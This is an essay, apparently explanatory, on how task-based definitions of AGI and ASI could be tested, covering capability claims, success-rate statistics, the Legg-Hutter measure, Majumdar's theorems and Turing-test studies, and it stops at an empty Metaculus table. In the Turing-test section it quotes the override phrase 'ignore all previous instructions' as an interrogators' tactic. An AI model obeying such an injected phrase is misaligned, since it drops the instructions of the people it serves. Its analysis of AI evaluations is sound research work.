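# Testing Whether an AI System Is AGI or ASI: Task-Based Definitions and the Missing Sharp Threshold

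## What AGI and ASI mean, and what a test of them must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or sorts mail. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that greatly exceeds human ability across that same range. People disagree about the exact wording of both, but most proposed definitions are task-based, meaning that a system counts as AGI or ASI once it can do some stated task or range of tasks, regardless of what goes on inside it. Such definitions sound easy to check by giving the system the tasks and seeing whether it can do them.

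### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that this technology and self-replicating factories might set off a new arms race. He meant systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle, and he added that they need not be conscious. (*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), includes the full definition in a list.) The phrase did not spread. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial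 General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates this to "2002 or so"; *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, dates it to 2001. Goertzel had doubts about "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others, but he liked the alternatives less.

Gubrud focused on whether AI could replace people at their work. Goertzel and Pennachin's book put more weight on whether an AGI could learn to solve kinds of problems that were unknown to it when it was built. Both ideas are still used as rival definitions.

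### The main families of definition

The oldest family of definitions requires a machine's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's. In Alan Turing's test, the prototype, a machine passes if "a considerable portion of a jury, who should not be experts about machines," takes it for a person.

Other definitions compare the system's cognition with people's. The philosopher David Chalmers, writing in 2010, defined human-level AI as AI "at least as intelligent as an average human". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set a higher bar for AGI in 2023, requiring an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

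OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns. He defines AGI as "a system capable of efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems" that it was not designed or trained for.

A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. One that had learned the routines of every office job might outperform people at most paid work and still do badly at anything its makers had not foreseen. A system that learned very quickly but had no trade and little knowledge would cope better with the unforeseen but fall short of people at most paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to be discussing the same thing because they all use the same word.

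The choice of wording moves forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. Some of that gap is reasonable, because automation also requires firms to install the machines. But even within a single definition, the way the surveyors framed the question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Many forecasts are now much earlier, so the gap is more informative than the dates themselves.

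Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of ASI in 2014, as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chalmers had already suggested a rough measure of how great the gap should be. He defined a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Level and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one thing, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. In ordinary use, people conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say "AGI" now mean ASI, or something about souls and consciousness. Official usage has added to the confusion since 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write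 "superintelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), the old statutory definition applies until a new one replaces it, and a proposal is due by 28 November. For now, "superintelligence" therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter.

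### Definition, operationalization, result, verdict

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived tend to confuse four things. A definition gives the meaning of the term. An operationalization is a rule that turns the definition into something an examiner can observe and score. A test result is one system's score under that rule, in one set-up. A verdict is someone's judgement of whether the system meets the definition.

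OpenAI's launch of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good case for distinguishing a definition of AGI from its operationalization. If AGI is defined as Chollet's efficient learner, one operationalization is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The system enters an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in words and must work out the goal and rules for itself.

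Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on that test. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher one came from an adapter that lets OpenAI's model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one is closer to what the model can do by itself, while the higher one measures a whole system that engineers have tuned.

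Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. They might still be right, but nobody can check a verdict that lacks all three. ARC Prize had a definition and a test, on which Astra scored very high, but it declined to call Astra AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organizers pointed out that closed puzzle worlds do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

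### One definition, followed through the chain

To get from a definition to a verdict, a tester has to choose tasks, fix the conditions, compare the system with people, combine the scores, set a threshold and decide. This is true even if AGI is defined plainly, as a system that can do any cognitive task a typical adult can do. Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed a protocol for measuring something very close to that ability, which makes it fairly easy to see where the choices arise.

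"Any cognitive task" covers endlessly many tasks, so the tester must choose a sample. Burnell and colleagues sort human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They want each faculty tested with a range of tasks that vary in format and in difficulty for people, and the test items kept private so that no system has seen the answers in training. They find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

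The word "cognitive" also excludes physical tasks that a typical adult can do, such as folding laundry. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalled, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The tasks that remained were roughly those a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

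Whether a system "can do" a task depends on which tools it may use, how much time it has, and how many attempts it gets. A test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system may search the web, but banning search makes the result a poor guide to the product people actually use. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how it works inside. They accept the odd consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, the software and tools around it. Results also vary randomly. The same system may finish a long task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the definition has no rule for deciding whether that counts as "can".

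**People.** A test has to replace the "typical adult" with a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. DeepMind proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work from the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. That is sensible, since many real tasks draw on schooling, but it slightly changes the original definition by excluding adults who left school early.

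**Combination.** For each of the ten faculties, the tester can calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten scores. A system that outperforms 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on memory has an average score of about 91 and a lowest score of 20. The phrase "any cognitive task" seems to require using the lowest score, because no amount of skill at algebra makes up for forgetting what the client said yesterday. A tester who uses the average is applying a more lenient definition, perhaps without noticing.

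The **threshold** is the score or condition at which the tester will say that a system has reached the stage. "Typical" suggests the median. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe include a system above the median on all ten faculties and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even at the 99th percentile, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They don't define AGI by either profile.

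Someone must then decide whether the system qualifies, using measurements that have error bars. A system at the 52nd percentile for social cognition, give or take five points, may or may not be above the median. Failure is easier to interpret than success. On the DeepMind view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence, but if a system passes every test, the tasks may still not have covered enough. Some researchers would rather report the profile of scores without a verdict. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that general intelligence is "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", although they declared in the same essay that AGI was already here.

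### Is it testable, and is there a line?

Task-based definitions of AGI and ASI raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can test a system against them in practice, with a finite number of tasks and people. The second is whether there is a point at which a system that was not AGI becomes AGI.

A large part of the practical difficulty is the jagged profile: a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Among people, those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, as Scientific American notes, so a short test reveals a fair amount about a person. A mathematician can nearly always fill in an expenses form. With an AI system that inference is much shakier. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, set several of Astra's scores side by side:

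| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out workflows close to real office routine | 41.4% |

These percentages do not share a scale. Without a human baseline for each test, 41.4% might be better or worse than an office worker would score, so the table only hints at a jagged profile. That is still reason to be wary of inferring a system's other abilities from its results in mathematics.

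The question of where to draw the line comes from the spectrum problem. Ability grows by degrees, so no single step marks the change from one stage to the next. Suppose a system can do 88% of the tasks on some long list this month, 89% next month and 90% the month after. A committee can declare that AGI begins at 90%, but the step from 89% to 90% is no different from the one before it. The law similarly picks a birthday to mark the end of childhood, which is also gradual. Philosophers call such words vague and have rival theories about them. Musser concludes that anyone who draws a precise line has simply "decided enough is enough". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, expects it to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point even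 afterwards, according to 吴. Brockman dated AGI only loosely when he said at the launch that in a couple of years people will look back and place its creation at "about this time".

Jaggedness and gradual growth are easy to confuse, but either could exist without the other. If AI improved slowly and at the same pace on every task, its abilities would be even, but there would still be no day on which it became AGI. AI could also gain each ability suddenly and completely, but years apart. Each ability would then have a sharp date, and the profile would stay jagged until the last one appeared.

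## What must be fixed before "can it do X" has an answer

Every task-based definition of AGI relies on the word "can", which is less precise than it seems. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses the example of an auctioneer who wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries to work out what people mean when they say that an AI model can do something. If she hands Kevin a vase and he correctly calls it a forgery, that is only weak evidence that he can, since he may have guessed. A wrong answer would also be weak evidence that he can't, since the light may have been poor.

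### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a creature has the capacity to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from research on infants. Infants stared longer at a puppet show when an object floated unsupported, as if surprised, which suggests that they know something about gravity. Yet babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They may do so simply because they have poor control of their hands.

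*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in the actual experiment. Either can occur without the other, just as a student can do well by cheating or know the material and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who test language models are alert to success without competence but mostly ignore the possibility that a model is competent and fails to show it.

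### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They reach this proposal by repairing a very simple test, in which the examiner gives the model one task under one set of conditions and judges it by the result.

The simple test doesn't account for luck. A program that ignores its input and strings words together at random has a tiny chance of answering any given question correctly, but nobody would say that it can do calculus. So the model has to succeed reliably on many tasks of the same kind.

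The conditions also matter. The same model may fail with one wording of the prompt and succeed with another, just as a person may fail at a task in a dark room but succeed in a lit one. Harding and Sharadin therefore require only that the model succeed reliably under some set of conditions.

Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be picking out the battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries. AI models do similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard collection of cause-and-effect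 pairs.

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at X. This does not assume that the model has intentions. They suggest checking for it by changing the input. For example, a model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when the examiner replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to always output 57 would fail the first check, and one instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second. The examiner discards the outputs that fail. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it can do X.

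This account does not require the model to work as a person would. A network that has learned an unfamiliar but general method of addition can add. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a giant table of memorised sums is different, because it is useless for any sum it does not contain.

The account has some awkward cases. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so the examiner cannot check the model with harmless rewordings. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt will ever make it produce any. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. A possible amendment they mention would also require that some action leading to X be practically available to the model.

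Ordinary refusals matter more for AGI claims. On this account, a model that declines a task it has the skill for still has the capability, although a customer who needs the task done still doesn't get it done. Harding and Sharadin handle such cases by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. The distinction also applies to memorisation. An auctioneer who only ever sells vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him. A definition of AGI is presumably about general ability, so memorised answers should not count towards meeting it.

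A different approach is to look inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view in which a model can add if any circuit in its network performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. It also describes a view closer to ordinary testing, in which a capability is always defined over a stated set of inputs. Task-based definitions of AGI need something like the second view, because a circuit that is never active doesn't help the model complete any task.

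### Why a failure proves less than a success

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Finding such conditions settles the question, but a failure rules out only the conditions the examiner tried, and there are always more to try. Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a system's best performance, and a bad result may just mean that the elicitation was weak.

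Millière and Rathkopf collect several examples of test conditions affecting how well language models do. Hu and Frank tested whether models register that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The explicit question added a demand that had little to do with grammar. In another case, people had outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback and the models had received neither. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

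Sometimes a model only needs more computation to get the right answer. One experimental model was given a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars". With more steps, the same model favoured "glow sticks" for the same question.

A model's admirers can explain away any failure by blaming it on a different ability from the one being tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at analogies between strings of letters when the puzzles used a reshuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the reshuffled puzzles require counting, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. That is a fair reply if the question is about analogy. It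 helps much less with a task-based definition of AGI, because a system that can't count will fail any tasks that involve counting, however good it is at analogies.

Failures become informative once testers remove the obvious obstacles. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps they only lack the right vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this safer evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. For an AI system, the equivalent is a record of the prompts, tools and computing budgets that the examiners tried before giving up. Harding and Sharadin add that a little extra training can replace a search through prompts. If a model succeeds after only a tiny amount of training, it probably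 had the ability already.

A single failed test item shows very little about what a model can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes of failure, including unstable output, ambiguous wording and a scoring program that cannot read the answer. A single success may also be due to luck or a memorised answer. But once the examiner has ruled those out, a long run of successes is hard to dismiss, because weak elicitation can hide an ability the model has but cannot produce one it lacks.

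### What has to be stated

"The model can do X" is therefore short for a much longer claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, set out the parts of an evaluation, from the identity of the system to the statistics. For a claim about AGI, these are the items most likely to change the answer:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version | Further training produces a different model, which may keep the same name. |
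| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart because of the harness. |
| Tools | A model that counts badly by itself may count well with a Python interpreter. |
| Time and money | A system that takes six hours to fix a small bug is much less useful than one that takes a minute, as Burnell and colleagues note. |
| Number of attempts | A system with a 30% chance on each attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. |
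| Reliability bar | A system that succeeds 60% of the time clears a bar of 50% and misses one of 80%. |
| Scorer | An AI judge may favour the output of its own model family, so Carro and colleagues recommend choosing one from outside the tested model's family. |

The reliability bar, the share of attempts that must succeed, is probably the item people omit most often. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, does state a success rate with its time horizons.

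With these items fixed, "the system can do X" becomes "the system succeeds at rate p or more on tasks drawn from D within budget B". Here p is the reliability bar, D is a distribution (a set of tasks with a probability of drawing each one), and B covers the tools, time, money and number of attempts. The version, harness and scorer are also part of the claim because they determine what "the system" and "succeeds" refer to.

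The word "rate" is still ambiguous, because it could mean a rate over tasks or over repeated attempts at one task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, so its pass rate is 90%. Now suppose the model gets worse and only 24 of the 40 attempts succeed, for a pass rate of 60%. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, in which case it has lost three tasks but remains dependable on six. Or it might solve each of the original nine on some attempts but none on all four, in which case it can still do everything it used to do, but not dependably.

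An average over all attempts doesn't distinguish a system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task from one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. A stricter rule sets a bar for each task, such as nine successes in ten attempts, and requires the system to clear it on, say, 95% of tasks drawn from D. A definition of AGI that says "can do any cognitive task" seems closer to the stricter rule.

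### Three runs out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems on a 32-step attack against a simulated computer network. In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10. Whether either version "can" carry out the attack depends on the success rate required.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a system's underlying success rate. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in forty, and three or fewer would be equally rare at a true rate of 65%. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

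Whether the models "can" finish the range depends on the reliability bar:

| Reliability bar | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Can | Can |
| 20% | Undecided | Can |
| 50% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 80% | Cannot | Undecided |
| 90% | Cannot | Cannot |

"Cannot" here means only that the success rate is too low under the conditions of this test. Better elicitation might raise it.

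These numbers alone don't strongly support even the claim that the newer checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success and finished nine of the twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by luck about 37% of the time. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points would take almost 400 runs.

The models can do it to some extent, since nobody completes 32 steps of a network attack three times by accident. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* separates capabilities that are absent, partly present and robustly present, and both results count as partly present. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly divides single tasks into those where the chance of success within a fixed computing budget is practically zero, those where it exceeds a chosen bound,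 and those in between, where results vary a lot.

The right bar also depends on what the system is for. An attacker who can retry without being caught needs only one success. Even if the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval for the weaker result, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. A company running the same exercise weekly as a security check would find a 60% success rate frustrating. So the same ten runs can reasonably support "it can" in a warning about risk and "it can't yet" in a decision about buying the product.

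### From one task to all tasks

AGI definitions cover a whole range of tasks. If an examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a long list and the system completes them all, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on the list is below about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the listed tasks would complete all 300 only about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when a system completes all n sampled tasks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n.

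An examiner can learn a lot from 300 tasks, whether the full list has ten thousand entries or ten billion. But the tasks must be drawn independently, because the examiner would learn much less from 300 variations on 30 puzzles.

A system that fails 1% of tasks may still be unable to do some kinds of task at all. If one task in 200 involves reading a handwritten form, and the system can never read one, it still has a 22% chance of a perfect score. Small failure rates also add up over long projects. A system with a 99% chance of completing each task will complete a hundred in a row only 37% of the time.

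The larger problem is that the result holds only for that list. If the tasks came from office work, 300 successes put no limit on the failure rate in surgery or diplomacy, and neither would more successes on office tasks.

No AI system could pass a test of every task, because some well-defined problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, are beyond every algorithm. Giving every conceivable problem equal weight wouldn't separate better learning methods from worse ones. By the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible pattern in the data, because anything that helps with one pattern hurts with another. Whoever designs a test of general ability therefore has to choose which tasks to weight more heavily.

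### A score over every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to choose the weights by formula. Their measure of "universal intelligence", published in 2007, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is the system whose intelligence is in question, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with some limits on the rewards. An environment μ sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.

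The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with 20 bits of complexity counts about a thousand times as much as one with 30. An agent scores highly by earning rewards in many environments, especially the simple ones. Legg and Hutter replace the examiner's choice of D with a general preference for simplicity.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some shorter programs will keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. An examiner could approximate the score by sampling short programs and cutting off those that run too long, but would then again have to choose a sample and a budget.

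The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two machines, which is fixed, but even a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

On a reference machine where the one-digit program "0" produces the game of chess and every other program begins with "1", chess alone has a weight of one half. A perfect chess player with no other ability would score at least 0.5, and a system that was brilliant at everything except chess could not score more than 0.5. No one would choose this machine in practice, but nothing in the formula rules it out, so the choice of machine depends on a judgement about which tasks matter.

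### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence on the choice of tasks is unavoidable and has drastic consequences. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a budget. The system must satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, is close to the reworded "can" above. It requires the system to reach a set level of performance on a task drawn from the distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. The other eight cover learning within a task, transfer to new tasks, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and keeping to constraints.

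Two of the theorems are correct. A system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. And if a system is judged by its lowest average score across all possible distributions, that score equals its score on its worst task, because one distribution contains only that task. Calling a system AGI without specifying the distribution of tasks is therefore an incomplete claim.

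An arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can stop a system from being AGI only if its failure rate is exactly at the limit. Majumdar claims in the fragility theorem that such a shift is enough whenever there is some task the system fails, but the proof has to move more than δ of the probability onto that task. Moving 2% of the probability to other tasks can't raise the failure rate by more than two percentage points. If the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system fails 1%, it would take a shift of more than four points to disqualify it.

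According to a theorem about robustness, the robustness condition fails if a permitted change to the tasks, such as a rewording, harms performance on any share of them. This theorem has a plainer fault, because its proof works only if the definition tolerates no such harm. With a tolerance of 5%, a rewording that harms performance on 1% of tasks would not violate the condition.

Majumdar also argues that no finite number of test tasks can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution. Any decision rule will fail to reliably distinguish some pair of distributions, where the system qualifies on one but not the other. This is right for cases very close to the threshold. Separating a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1% would take more than 100,000 tasks. Testing works well away from the threshold. A system that fails 5% of the time would have about two chances in ten million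 of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

One of Majumdar's results supports testing. It limits the expected gap between a system's average score on n sampled tasks and its true average over the distribution to √(2I/n), where I measures how much the system has absorbed about those particular tasks. The smaller I is, the lower this limit. If the system has learned nothing from the test tasks, I is zero and the test is right on average, with only random error remaining. Majumdar reads the result as a limit on what tests can show and draws the opposite conclusion, that measured gains are unreliable when I is small.

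Majumdar's theorem that AGI is undecidable relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem says that no program can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Majumdar treats being AGI as a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It would follow that no procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake, including one that an AI system runs on itself.

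That would not rule out a statistical estimate for one system. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that judges every possible program without error. It therefore rules out a perfect checker that reads any piece of code and decides whether it calculates payroll tax correctly, but accountants still test payroll software by giving it payrolls. Similarly, the examiner with 300 tasks has only one program to judge, accepts a 5% risk of error, and runs the system instead of reading its code. An AI system could test itself in the same way, though other people might want the results checked.

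Rice's theorem probably does not apply to everything Majumdar covers. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems must stay within a budget of time and computation. If the list of tasks is finite and every run has to stop, a checker could in principle run the system on all of them and count the ones it completes.

A forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive once the tasks, budget and level of performance are fixed. The question is then when a system will succeed on 95% of these tasks within this budget, and the answer could be next year or never. Majumdar concludes that forecasting a date for AGI is a category error, but that is true only of forecasts that leave these terms unspecified.

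## Definitions that name particular tasks

Some definitions avoid weighting every possible task by naming a few tasks and counting any system that completes them as generally intelligent. The choice of tasks is then public, and anyone can ask what the system must do, who judges it and what counts as a pass. Researchers have tested real systems against several of these definitions, at least in part.

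### The imitation game

Turing's 1950 proposal is the oldest and best known. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the human. Turing thought this was a broad test because she could ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He suggested five minutes of questioning and predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly. People often treat that prediction as a pass mark. He didn't settle how much the interrogators should know about machines, and in parts of the paper both witnesses pretend to be women.

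The first serious attempts to run the Turing test with large language models used an easier version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a more controlled experiment and found rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

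Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used Turing's arrangement with two witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as interrogators and witnesses. Games lasted at most five minutes, with a median of eight messages. The machine witnesses included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Some models received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background, such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, rarely writes more than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world.

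| Machine witness | Prompt | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Bare | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Bare | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Bare | 21% |

If the interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but usually mistook the machine for the human. GPT-4.5 with its persona showed more of what they took to be signs of a human than the real people did.

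Few people took this as proof of AGI, and the table shows one good reason. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more capable. Jones and Bergen reply that a prompt is as legitimate a part of the system as ELIZA's hand-written rules, and that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in every game it won. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate people, but it gives little support to the claim that the model is generally intelligent.

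The interrogators rarely tested intelligence either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human, so a model that knows a great deal has to appear to know less. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few of them tried this. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in *On Jagged AGI* that "we really don't know what that actually means" when an AI passes.

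### Coffee, a degree and a job

Other proposals require useful tasks rather than deception. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, in which AI systems would have to do jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug in a kitchen it has never seen. Goertzel's robot student would have to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. The AGI Society lists all three among the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

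The coffee test is easy to judge, since anyone can see whether there is coffee. But Wozniak gave no number of kitchens, no time limit and no rule about broken mugs, so it is unclear whether one success in a tidy kitchen would count. The test is also largely a test of robotics. Most current definitions of AGI exclude physical work, and a system that knew exactly how to make coffee could still fail because its gripper was clumsy. GPT-6 Astra couldn't attempt the test without a robot. A firm could also train a robot on thousands of kitchens, and success would then show skill in kitchens but not general intelligence.

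The robot student is a broader test with experienced examiners and an established pass mark. Its main drawback is that a degree takes three or four years, while AI companies replace their leading models within months, so by the end of a strict version, probably nobody would still be using the model tested. Giving the model only the exams would be faster, but it would remove most of what makes the proposal interesting, such as testing whether the model can detect and correct an early misunderstanding of the course.

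Nilsson's test is the broadest and vaguest of the three. It has no rule for who decides whether a job has been done "acceptably", and its result is a fraction, so someone still has to choose what fraction counts as AGI.

### Two questions on a forecasting site

The forecasting site Metaculus has had to be more precise because it must eventually declare its questions settled. Two of its questions have become common reference points for when AGI will arrive. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), depends on four achievements. One achievement involves Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes some common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The earlier example about jars and glow sticks works in much the same way.

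| Weakly general AI | What counts as a pass | Status |
|---|---|---|
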